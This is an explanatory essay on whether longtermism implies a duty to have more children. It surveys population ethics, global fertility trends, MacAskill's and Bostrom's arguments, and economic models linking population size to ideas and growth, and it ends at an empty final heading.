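# Does longtermism imply having more children and maximizing population growth?

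## What do longtermism and pronatalism claim, and what is happening to birth rates?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) contrasts longtermism with familiar calls for long-range thinking about climate change or poverty, which look ahead decades or perhaps a century. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children, or that society should encourage them to.

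People often assume that a longtermist must be a pronatalist, though neither definition mentions the other, because the case for longtermism rests partly on how many people could live in the future. The philosopher William MacAskill introduces that case in his book *What We Owe the Future* with the words "Future people count. There could be a lot of them." *With a Whimper*, a chapter by the economists Geruso and Spears for the Oxford collection, describes how he pictured the number. He supposed that ten billion people live on Earth at any time for another 500 million years, and he drew stick figures that each stand for ten billion lives. The book has room for five pages of them, but the full count would take about twenty thousand. If that many lives are at stake, having more babies looks like the obvious thing to do.

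### Four claims that the debate runs together

"More babies would be good for the future" can mean at least four things:

1. Extra good lives make the world better.
2. A long depopulation, meaning a fall in world population that continues generation after generation, would be bad.
3. Raising births now is a priority.
4. People have a duty to have children, or society should make the population as large as possible.

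Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the next. The value of extra lives is an ethical question, but the harm of depopulation is largely a factual one, since a person who sees no value in additional lives as such may still fear that a shrinking world would be poorer or easier to wipe out. The philosopher Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, likewise separates the question of how people affect everyone else from the question of whether human lives have value in themselves. Calling births a priority also requires that somebody knows how to increase them and that the effort would do more good than the same effort spent elsewhere. A duty requires still more, since many things would be good to do without being obligatory.

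Geruso and Spears treat the claims separately. They believe that extra good lives have value, but they set that belief aside in their chapter and argue on economic grounds that depopulation threatens the future. The demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois dispute the economics. IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?* summarizes their argument that the talk of crisis rests on outdated assumptions. Geruso and Spears mainly ask for research, because they think nobody yet knows how to raise births. They write that when governments force people to have babies, or forbid them to, the usual result is wrecked lives. The critic Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that their later book makes pronatalist arguments without ever using the word. Whether he is right depends on which of the four claims the word stands for.

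Public campaigners tend to move more quickly from calling depopulation harmful to ranking it against other problems. Elon Musk said in 2022 that population collapse is "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil, 2024) quotes this line as typical of the alarm about depopulation.

### What an extra life is worth

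Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different people in them, includes several views on whether extra good lives make the world better. These views differ, for example, in how they compare two worlds. World A has 10 billion people, each with wellbeing of 100. World Z has 2 trillion people, each with wellbeing of 1, a life barely worth living.

Suppose world A has 10 billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each, and world Z has 2 trillion people with 1 unit each. On the total view, the better world is the one with more wellbeing altogether, so Z is better, with 2 trillion units to A's 1 trillion. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, following Derek Parfit, and many treat it as a reason to reject the total view. On the average view, the better world is the one with more wellbeing per person, which is A. On a critical-level view, a life improves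 the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a set level above zero. If that level is 2, each life in A contributes 98 and each life in Z contributes minus 1. The totals are 980 billion for A and minus 2 trillion for Z, so A is again better.

On the person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone who would exist either way. If A and Z have no inhabitants in common, neither is better for anybody, so the view yields no ranking. If the 10 billion people of A would also live in Z, but with welfare of 1 instead of 100, then A is better because Z would be much worse for them.

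Now add a single newcomer to world A, someone whose arrival leaves everyone else exactly as well off as before.

| View | A or Z? | Add a happy life at 80 | Add a life at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Z | Better, by 80 | Better, by 1 |
| Average | A | Very slightly worse | Very slightly worse |
| Critical level of 2 | A | Better, by 78 | Worse, by 1 |
| Person-affecting | Depends on who exists in both | Neutral | Neutral |

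The average column may look odd. A life at 80 is very good, but adding it to a world where everyone else is at 100 lowers the average by about two billionths of a unit. A more troubling result is that in a world where everyone suffers horribly, adding a person who suffers slightly less raises the average. The critical-level view also has a troubling result, since it implies that adding a life at 1 makes the world worse even though that life is good for the person living it.

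Every extra good life is therefore an improvement only on the total view. Even on that view, the goal is to increase total wellbeing rather than the number of people. Fifty billion people with a wellbeing level of 10 each have half as much total wellbeing as ten billion people at 100 each.

### Where birth rates stand

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, a demographers' digest of UN figures, reports that 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68% of the world's people, have rates below 2.1. Africa is the only region still well above 2.1, at 4.0 births per woman, down from 6.5 in 1950, according to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about global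 fertility trends*.

World population is still growing. United Nations demographers expected it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then begin to fall. They put the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier.

These are still the UN's latest full projections. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (The Overpopulation Project, 2026) reports that the UN has postponed the next edition to 2027. Newer estimates are lower. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that they estimate the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades before the UN's date. Part of their evidence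 is that 37 countries together recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

The exact year global fertility falls below replacement is uncertain. The gap is a few hundredths of a child per woman, which is smaller than the likely error in the data, as the two economists warn in *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. Fernández-Villaverde had earlier chosen 2023 in an interview with the journalist Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. He also said that his projection matches the UN's low-fertility scenario, so the dispute is over which UN scenario the world is following.

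### Why a low rate compounds

Replacement fertility is slightly more than two children per woman for two reasons. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 births to have 100 daughters, and a few of those daughters will die before they can have children. In rich countries, the replacement rate is about 2.1. Child mortality is higher elsewhere, so Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick use 2.2 for the world.

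If the fertility rate stays below that level, each generation is smaller than the last, so the population keeps shrinking even if the rate stops falling. Assuming for simplicity that the break-even point is two children per woman, a rate of 1.5 makes each generation three-quarters the size of the previous one, a 44% fall over two generations. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), an economics blog post, reports that 1.5 is already the average of the world's 115 richest countries. After ten generations, a rate of 1.66 would leave about 16% of the starting number, and a rate of 1.9 about 60%.

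The decline starts late because of population momentum. Large generations born decades ago are still having children, and their own parents are still alive. A couple with one child has not replaced itself, but the family is larger until the grandparents die. According to Geruso and Spears's reading of the UN data, annual births worldwide peaked in 2014, but the world's population has kept growing since.

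### If the world settled at 1.66

Geruso and Spears asked what would happen if low fertility lasted. They based their answer on a model they built with two co-authors, which *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The model tracks each generation in each country as its members age, have children and die. It follows the UN's central projection up to 2100. After that, each country's fertility moves by 3% every five years until it reaches a chosen long-run rate, while life expectancy rises to 100.

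Their main example uses 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. In that scenario, fewer than 30 billion more people would be born (the 2024 paper gives 26 billion), equivalent to three of MacAskill's five million stick figures. Roughly 120 billion people have been born so far, so four-fifths of all the people who will ever live would already have been born. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to about 20 million by 2350, a level last seen in the ninth century.

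The choice of 1.66 as the fertility rate makes little difference on the timescale of a species. Births fall below 20 million a year in 2345 at that rate, in 2240 at the East Asian rate of 1.2, and in 2495 at the South American rate of 1.8.

These results depend on fertility settling at such a level and staying there, and Spears and colleagues state plainly that their scenarios are not predictions. They did not design the model for a tiny population and do not expect its results to hold at that scale. They also ran scenarios in which fertility climbs back to replacement, which eventually stops the population's fall but does not reverse it. If the climb begins in 2125, world population levels off at about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, the level is between 2 and 4 billion.

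Other assumptions lead to very different population sizes. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 that the demographer Samir KC published in November 2026. In his central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population is 4.2 billion in 2300. Across all his scenarios, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

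Geruso and Spears cite an estimate by the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková of a 90% chance that world fertility stays below replacement through 2300. A common reply is that high-fertility groups such as the Amish will eventually outnumber everyone else, but Geruso and Spears answer that fertility within these groups is falling too, and that many of their children do not keep their parents' way of life. Karpf's objection that later generations may want different things is harder to answer. Japan has been below replacement for about fifty years, and few countries have been for much longer, so the record is decent evidence about fertility in 2100 but rather thin evidence about 2300.

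### Has any government reversed the fall?

No country has yet come back from very low fertility to replacement and stayed there. The best test is completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year had by the end of their childbearing years. In the Human Fertility Database, a collection of high-quality national records, 24 countries have fallen below 1.9 on this measure. None has returned to the replacement level of 2.1, according to Geruso and Spears in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?*

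Annual birth rates can mislead because they depend on when people have children as well as how many they have. Suppose a baby bonus persuades a couple to have their second child when the mother is 27 instead of 34. The annual rate rises, but the family still ends up with two children. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) argues that pronatalist policies often work this way. Romania is a grim example. Its communist government banned abortion and made modern contraception very hard to get. The annual rate rose sharply for a short time, but women's completed fertility did not change.

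Financial support has a better record of raising birth rates than coercion, though researchers disagree about how much better. *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility* (Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues, 2023) reviewed experiments and natural experiments in low-fertility countries and found that more childcare raises completed fertility and that financial incentives raise births in both the short and long run. A research summary from Population Europe describes the effects of cash as probably temporary but reports lasting gains from some large reforms. At the optimistic end, *Monetary Incentives Increase Fertility* (Anders, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, looked at 17 countries with major cash programmes and found that fertility rates rose by about 9%.

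Even that figure would raise a country's fertility rate from 1.5 to about 1.64. AEI's *Hungary's Fertility Outcomes Highlight Pro-Natal Policy Limitations* cites an estimate that $250 billion of extra spending a year would add 0.2 children per woman, too little to lift a rate of 1.6 to replacement. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 budget year. Its fertility rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025.

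## Does valuing future people give us a duty to have more children?

Whether people ought to have more children is a separate question from whether governments know how to raise birth rates. The economist John Quiggin writes in *Utilitarianism* that longtermism makes it our main goal to produce as many descendants as possible, provided that total wellbeing rises. Chapter 8 of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the best place to test this claim, because MacAskill argues there that extra happy people make the world better.

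### MacAskill's case for making happy people

MacAskill rejects the intuition of neutrality, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summarised in 1973 as the view that morality favours making people happy but is indifferent about making happy people. MacAskill writes that, other things being equal, "having more happy people makes the world a better place". *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (Bramble, 2023) treats this idea as the foundation of longtermism.

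In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains the main argument for such a duty. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to have a child who would spend a whole life in agony. If the child's condition were made gradually milder, at some point having the child would be neither good nor bad. Having a healthy child would be better than having this one, which is why a pregnant woman should take a vitamin that prevents the condition. So if having the mildly ill child is exactly as good as having no child, having a healthy child is better than having none.

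A defender of neutrality can deny that having a child is exactly as good as not having one. Someone may think a career in law is neither better nor worse than a career in music, and still think so after the law firm adds £100 to the salary. The raise improves the law job without making it better than the music job. Having a child and not having one may be hard to rank in the same way. If so, having the healthy child need not be better than having no child.

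Alexander resists for a different reason. Once he agrees that adding happy people is an improvement, a series of plausible steps leads him to the repugnant conclusion, so he would rather reject the first step. MacAskill is willing to accept the conclusion. He and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that implying it is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, complains that MacAskill's book defends the total view in about four pages, although many philosophers still regard that view as a non-starter. Magnus Vinding, in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, objects that the chapter does not address whether happy lives can make up for extremely miserable ones.

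MacAskill is not certain of the total view either. He divides his confidence among several theories and ends up with what he calls a "low but positive critical level". Suppose, for example, that someone is 80% confident in the total view and 20% confident in a critical-level view with the level set at 10. A new life with wellbeing of 50 is worth 50 on the first theory and 40 on the second, for an expected value of 48. A new life with wellbeing of 1 is worth 1 on the first and minus 9 on the second, for an expected value of minus 1. Both expected values equal the person's wellbeing minus 2, so the mixture works like a critical-level view with the level at 2.

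With a level that low, adding almost any good life counts as an improvement. That is why MacAskill hopes for a big civilization. He writes that if its people are well enough off, a civilization that is "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good".

MacAskill's remarks about parenthood are more modest. *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes the relevant pages, 187 and 188. He says that children grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and develop new ideas, and that having a good enough life is also good for the child. But he says governments should not limit access to contraception or ban abortion. In his last chapter he lists having children, along with political activism and spreading good ideas, among the personal decisions that seem especially high-impact, though he considers career choice far more important. His pronatalism is mild, in that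 he thinks having children is good but does not say that anyone must.

He has since become less satisfied with adding up wellbeing. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he presents a theory he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He wants to avoid both the repugnant conclusion and "fanaticism", the total view's implication that we should give up a guaranteed utopia for a minuscule chance of something vastly bigger. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains that, on the new theory, wellbeing stops adding value once enough similar lives exist. Doubling a civilization would then not always double its value. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that one person's happiness would count for less merely because someone else had already enjoyed the same kind.

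### Space settlement and the case for safety

Some of the largest population figures in this debate come from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimates how many lives are lost while humanity delays settling space. Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ stars. He supposed that an advanced civilization could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, for a total of 10³⁸. If each life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost for every century of delay, or about 10²⁹ per second. His more cautious estimate counts only biological humans, with 10 billion around an average star, and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

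Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, even though these figures seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, whereas extinction would prevent settlement altogether. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Speed matters more on a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, because people alive today can enjoy the benefits only if the technology arrives before they die.

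In this calculation, the eventual population depends on the number of stars and how many people each can support, not on present birth rates. If humanity grew by 1% a year until it filled the available space, starting with 1% more people would get it there one year sooner. By Bostrom's estimate, gaining that year is worth about as much as cutting existential risk by one in a billion. More births now would matter much more if they affected whether humanity ever reached the stars, but the argument for them would then be about survival rather than population growth.

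### Births compared with lower risk

We can compare the two directly using MacAskill's picture of a future with ten billion people alive at a time for 500 million years. If each person lives for a century, that future contains 5 × 10¹⁶ lives.

| Change | Expected extra lives |
|---|---|
| 100 million extra births with no lasting effect | 10⁸ |
| Extinction risk falls by one in a million | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
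| 100 million extra births that make every later generation 1% larger | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

Whether the tiny reduction in risk is worth more than a baby boom depends on whether the boom permanently enlarges the population. The reduction is worth 500 times as much as a boom with no lasting effect on population size, but a boom that permanently enlarges the population is worth 10,000 times as much as the reduction.

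The increase would not have to persist forever. An extra 100 million people in each generation would match the reduction in risk after 500 generations, or 50,000 years if each generation takes a century. A one-in-10,000 chance of a permanent increase would also match it. Longtermists therefore can't dismiss births just because the future is enormous, since an enormous future multiplies the effect of any lasting change. They need a reason to think later populations would end up the same size anyway.

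The three figures in the table also matter only if an extra life is a gain. They give someone who is neutral about adding people no reason to favour any option, although preventing extinction would still save everyone alive at the time.

### Strong longtermism without the total view

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that strong longtermism does not require the total view, which implies that extra births are good in themselves. They concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on whether one values additional lives. Their other main example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In the scenarios they consider, such systems shape civilization for a very long time, a large population exists whatever happens, and the choices people make now affect how good those lives are. Someone who sees no value in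 adding people can still care about how well those future people live.

One difficulty is that our choices affect who is born. Plant imagines a policy that causes Bob to be born instead of Angela. Even if Bob is happier than Angela would have been, the policy has not made anyone's life better. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Over centuries it affects practically everyone, so on a strict person-affecting view nobody can improve the far future.

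Greaves and MacAskill reply that a theory is implausible if it cannot rank two futures just because different people live in them. They point to "wide" person-affecting views, which match each person in one population with a person in the other and compare their wellbeing. A wide view ranks a billion happy people above a billion miserable ones even if nobody belongs to both groups. This is a good reply, but anyone who adopts a wide view gives up the idea that made person-affecting views attractive, that an improvement must be an improvement for somebody.

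Neutrality may also offer less protection from longtermism than people hope. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, discusses a problem that the philosopher John Broome named "greedy neutrality". Suppose a policy makes everyone alive today much worse off but also leads to a billion extra happy people. The loss alone would clearly be bad, but a theory that is neutral about the extra people may judge the policy as a whole to be neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The extra people then offset the harm, even though adding them was supposed to make no difference. Steele concludes that people who want to resist longtermist demands would do better to challenge the factual assumptions behind them.

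A simpler reason why strong longtermism implies nothing definite about family size is that it concerns only people's most important choices. Greaves and MacAskill's examples are how a society spends its money, how a philanthropist donates, and which career a graduate chooses. They add that their thesis would hold even if the same claim were false of every other decision. A person could therefore accept strong longtermism, spend a career preventing pandemics, and consistently have no opinion about how many children anyone should have.

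### From a good thing to a duty

Even if extra happy lives are good, it does not follow that anyone has a duty to create them. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* examines the gap between saying which option is best and saying which one a person ought to choose. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to take the best ways of affecting the long-run future because these are so much better than the alternatives, which Mogensen calls a stakes-sensitivity argument. Even if this argument works for decisions that affect trillions of people, it is hard to apply to one couple, because the stakes are roughly one life unless their child starts a line of descendants that permanently enlarges the population.

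Most people also believe in the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not wrong to decide against having a child who would be happy. The philosopher Johann Frick explains the asymmetry by treating our reasons to make people happy as conditional on their existing. Similarly, people should keep the promises they make, but they don't have to make extra promises just to have more to keep.

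Chappell also rejects a duty to have more children, but he accepts that creating happy lives is good. In *The No Duty No Good Fallacy*, he criticizes people who infer that creating happy lives can't be good because, if it were, everyone would have to have as many children as possible. Nobody would argue that saving dialysis patients can't be good because, if it were, everyone would have to give up a kidney. Pregnancy is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, he says, and it leads to either years of raising a child or the pain of giving one up. People also have a strong claim to decide what happens to their own bodies and genetic material.

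If the burden of having children is what defeats the duty to have them, the duty should return when the burden is removed. Bramble tests this with a thought experiment in which you have a wand that creates trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody will ever meet them. Waving it places no burden on you. Bramble thinks there would be nothing bad about putting it down and getting on with your life. Chappell can't appeal to pregnancy or parenting here, so he would need either to say that you should wave the wand or to find another excuse for not waving it. Anyone who shares Bramble's reaction has some reason to doubt that extra lives are valuable in themselves. The disagreement makes little difference to real parents, because having children always places some burden on them.

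The philosopher Tina Rulli objects to "pronatalist longtermism" at an earlier stage. She argues that MacAskill's case for a well-populated future leaves out moral considerations that most people would accept. Under her alternative, which she calls a critical benefit theory, we can work to prevent serious harm to the generations that will actually exist without making an intensive effort to create more people. This keeps much of what draws people to longtermism, but it gives less support to preventing a painless extinction, which would leave no later generation to harm.

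### Reproductive freedom and government policy

Some critics worry less about duties than about the effects of a movement praising births. In the comments on Chappell's post, an academic whose paper he had cited argued that because longtermism is a view about society's priorities, its supporters will want people to see having children as morally good, and that moral ideas about procreation have long helped to subordinate women. Chappell agreed that people should see having children as good, but compared it to adoption and kidney donation, which are good but "100% up to individuals". That view protects women from being forced or blamed, but does less to protect them from relatives or politicians who have come to see their childlessness as a missed opportunity.

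Schliesser worries that MacAskill is not clear about how much coercion a sympathetic government could use. MacAskill never proposes forcing anyone, but he does encourage political activism and voting. Even with limits on contraception and abortion ruled out, a state could, for instance, favour the parents it expects to produce future taxpayers and inventors. Schliesser thinks population ethics encourages an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices. A commenter asked whether, by the same reasoning, environmental ethics encourages an unhealthy interest in what other people buy.

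Much of Schliesser's case relies on what MacAskill doesn't say. Those omissions are weak evidence of what MacAskill wants, but better evidence that the theory needs added protections for rights. Bramble reports that MacAskill accepts such protections and rejects the idea that the ends always justify the means. However, those protections come from his other moral beliefs, not from the value of a large future.

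James Hughes argues for a left-wing pronatalism from longtermist premises. In a 2024 talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he accepts that future people's interests count but doubts that anyone can predict what will help them after 2100. He therefore gives later effects less weight, falling to zero by 2100. In one version, a benefit that arrives by 2035 counts six times as much as the same benefit in 2080. Hughes expects people this century to be better off if populations age and shrink more slowly. He recommends child allowances, parental leave and free childcare, healthcare and university, and he rejects any restriction on reproductive freedom.

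Hughes bases his argument for more births on pensions and labour shortages in the coming decades, not on the trillions of people who might live later. He also admits that financial incentives have had only marginal effects so far, though he thinks no country has yet offered enough.

### How effective altruists argue about parenthood

Many longtermists belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Discussions on the movement's online forum show no consensus that members should have large families on principle. A common position is that people should have children if they want them and not otherwise. One contributor compares the wish for children to the wish for a romantic relationship, which few people would try to justify by its effect on the world. Another keeps a firm boundary between the part of life for helping strangers and the part for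 family.

Other members emphasize that raising a child takes time and money that could go to charity or to important work. One frequent contributor puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that parenthood is the most effective use of those resources. Supporters of having children answer that a movement that disapproved of it would drive away talented people. They also hope that some children will take up their parents' values and do a great deal of good. That hope is a weak reason to have a child, because university groups can reach many more potential recruits with the same effort. Several parents on the forum also warn that it's unfair to raise a child to have an impact.

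One forum post compares the cost of adding a life with the cost of saving one. For the sake of argument, it assumes the total view, on which creating a person who will live 73 years is worth about as much as preventing the death of an infant who would live just as long. By the estimate it uses, malaria nets save a life in Nigeria for about $3,100. An extra birth in the United States costs about $300,000 in subsidies, nearly a hundred times as much. At that price, the 100 million births in the table above would cost $30 trillion.

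Changing regulations might be much cheaper than paying subsidies. The same post cites an estimate that American child car seat rules prevent about 8,000 births a year, because a third seat often does not fit in the back of a car. At $3,100 per birth, relaxing the rules would be worth about $25 million a year, before subtracting the harm to children who would travel less safely. These figures all assume that creating a life is as valuable as saving one, which the author doubts most people really accept. If a new life counted half as much, a birth would have to cost less than $1,550 to compete with malaria nets.

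Another contributor tells people worried about population to give $10,000 for malaria nets, arguing that this adds about as many people as having two children. A reply points out that this assumes birth rates stay the same when fewer children die. Parents who expect their children to survive often have fewer of them, so saving a life may add less than one person to the population.

Animal suffering complicates the case for both creating and saving lives. Most people eat meat, much of it from factory farms, and one person's diet can involve thousands of animals over a lifetime. If those animals suffer badly enough and their suffering counts, creating or saving a human life could lower total wellbeing even if the person is happy. Effective altruists call this the meat-eater problem. The problem is greater for an extra birth in the United States than for a life saved in Nigeria, because Americans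 eat far more meat.

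## Would fewer births damage the long-term future, and does AI change the answer?

The argument that a shrinking population would leave later generations poorer or in more danger comes mostly from economics, particularly the claim that people are the source of new ideas.

### People, ideas and income

In most modern theories of economic growth, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea, such as a vaccine recipe, without using it up. The stock grows faster when more people add to it.

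The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens if the population falls by a fixed percentage every year. Fewer people look for ideas each year, so new ideas dwindle. Income per person approaches a ceiling while the population heads towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. The ceiling, as a multiple of today's income, is:

y*/y₀ = (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

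- y₀ is income per person today, and y* is the level at which it stops growing.
- g is the current growth rate of income per person.
- η is the rate at which the population shrinks each year.
- γ measures how much a larger population raises income in the long run. If γ is 1/3, doubling the population eventually makes each person about 26% richer.
- λ measures how research output responds to the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as much research.

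Suppose, for illustration, that g = 2%, η = 1%, γ = 1/3 and λ = 1. The expression in brackets is then 7, and its cube root is about 1.9, so income levels off at about 1.9 times today's. If the population shrank by 0.5% a year instead of 1%, income would level off at about 2.4 times today's. In a simpler version of the model, where ideas never get harder to find, the ceiling with a 1% decline would be about 7.4 times today's income.

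The ceiling exists because a population that shrinks by 1% a year forever has a finite number of person-years ahead of it, equal to what today's population would live through in a century if its size stayed constant. A constant population would therefore reach the same 1.9 after 100 years, but its figure would keep rising, to about 3.1 after 500.

Jones also models parents as having children because they love them, without considering the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else. A planner who counted those ideas would want more births. But if society waits too long to raise births, it has so much knowledge per person that another person's ideas add little, and even the planner would let the population dwindle. Jones describes his analysis as "not a prediction but rather a study of one force".

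Other forces have contributed more than population growth to rising incomes in recent decades. A 2022 assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum uses Jones's figures for the United States, where income per person grew by about 2% a year over 60 years. Population growth accounted for about 0.3 percentage points of that, and a rising share of people working in research accounted for 0.7. Only about 1% of Americans do research. If that share keeps growing by 2% a year, it will take 90 years to reach 6%, so the number of researchers could grow for a long time without population growth.

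### Could stagnation be dangerous?

In chapter 7 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that stagnation could leave humanity stuck at a dangerous level of technology. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels with no good replacement. A future society might know how to engineer deadly viruses but not how to stop them. Even a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years.

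Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) generalize this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If some risky technology already exists, stagnation isn't safe. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically above zero and may be high.

The forum assessment accepts that stagnation would be harmful but argues that MacAskill exaggerates the danger. He puts the chance of stagnation this century at about 35%, while the assessment suggests 5–20%. It adds that a society stuck with a dangerous technology could ban it, as societies have declined to clone human beings. That reply works better for cloning than for fossil fuels, since banning fossil fuels in the 1920s would have shut down much of the economy.

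A smaller population might also be easier to wipe out, since having more people at the start of a nuclear war generally means more survivors to rebuild. But refuges and emergency food supplies would probably provide the same protection at a fraction of the cost of a baby boom.

### The case in *After the Spike*

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso made the case against depopulation for a general audience in their book *After the Spike* (2025). Besides valuing extra good lives in themselves, they think the people who remained in a depopulated world would be worse off. In an earlier chapter for longtermists, they give three economic reasons: more people discover more ideas, can specialize more narrowly, and can share fixed costs. Developing a drug costs roughly the same whether ten people or a thousand have the disease, so a smaller world would leave more diseases untreated.

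The usual objection is that fewer people would be better for the climate. They reply that the world needs to stop adding carbon to the atmosphere within a few decades, but a fall in births now would hardly change the number of adults by then. Once net emissions are zero, an extra billion people would add none. Kuruc (2026) likewise argues in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* that the environmental gains from depopulation are far smaller than most people think.

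Geruso and Spears reject coercion, and Oppenheimer (2025) notes in *Making the Case for People* that they neither propose policies nor demand massive families. They want people to think harder about what kind of future to build. This makes their book hard to criticise as a programme for government, but it also gives convinced readers little to do.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that "more good is better" leaves out the bad. By the critic's figures, doubling the population would mean 560 million people with depression instead of 280 million, and twice as many people in prison camps and war zones. Other readers say that poverty keeps most potential inventors from inventing anything, so education could make up for many of the inventors lost to fewer births.

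The blog post *If something can’t go on forever, it will stop* (2025) challenges the claim that a modern economy needs billions of people. In the second half of the twentieth century, the rich countries of the OECD did most of the world's manufacturing and innovation and were largely self-sufficient except for some raw materials. Their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980.

This is a strong reply for the next few centuries. In the scenario where fertility settles at 1.66, births fall to 10 million a year in 2445. If people live to 100 by then, the population would still be at least a billion. But the reply doesn't show that a billion people would make progress as fast as ten billion, and in that scenario the population keeps falling after 2445.

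### Does a larger population only speed up history?

Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, accepts that more people produce ideas faster but denies that this makes lives better on average. The economist Edmund Phelps said he would not halve every past generation for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc replies that halving each generation would delay the expected arrival of someone like Mozart, but would also halve the number of people living in each year before he arrived, so just as many people would live without his music.

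In his example, 20 billion people each live for 100 years, and a life-improving invention requires a trillion person-years of effort. If half the people live in the first century and half in the second, the invention arrives in year 100, so only the second group has it, for their whole lives. If all 20 billion live at once, it arrives in year 50 and everyone has it for half their life. Either way, people spend a trillion person-years without the invention and a trillion with it.

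The same reasoning applies to the shrinking and constant populations in Jones's model. Both go through the same sequence of incomes until they have lived as many person-years as today's population would live in a century. The constant population does better only because more people live after that point, with higher incomes.

Kuruc's exact tie depends on several assumptions. A larger population leaves each person with less knowledge if people working at the same time often duplicate each other's research, and with more if they help each other or if societies gradually forget what they know. When λ is 0.75, so that doubling the researchers less than doubles the ideas, a larger population is slightly worse for each person if societies forget 0.1% of their knowledge a year and slightly better if they forget 0.3%. Nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish between those rates.

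Kuruc argues that a larger market doesn't break the tie either. It makes new inventions more profitable, but it also makes selling existing products more profitable, so the share of people who choose research stays the same. But his argument applies only to ideas. It doesn't refute the parts of Geruso and Spears's case that rest on specialization and shared fixed costs, which depend on how many people are alive at once.

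Even if a larger population doesn't improve the average life, it could increase the number of lives, depending on how humanity ends. The table gives Kuruc's results when λ is 1 and nobody forgets anything.

| What ends humanity | If the population is larger, how many people ever live? |
|---|---|
| An asteroid on a fixed date | More |
| A dangerous invention | The same number |
| A rogue individual, with each person equally likely to be the one | The same number |
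| A risk that technology gradually reduces | More |
| Pressure on the environment from too many people at once | Unclear |
| Fertility that stays below replacement | More |

If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, a larger population means more people live before then. Those extra people also have the most knowledge to draw on, so they raise average income over all of history. If a dangerous invention ends humanity instead, a larger population reaches it sooner, but exactly the same number of people will have lived by then.

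Kuruc cites a 2023 study in which experienced forecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and attributed almost all of it to human-made dangers, with natural causes making up only 0.004 percentage points. He therefore suggests, as a best guess, that population size "truly does nothing but accelerate history". He also concludes that larger populations probably increase the expected number of lives. The two claims are compatible because a larger population is neutral in the most likely cases and beneficial in several of the others.

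Institutions might learn to prevent or control a dangerous invention before it proves fatal. If they need calendar time to do that, slower technological progress could be safer.

### Do extra births today make the future population larger?

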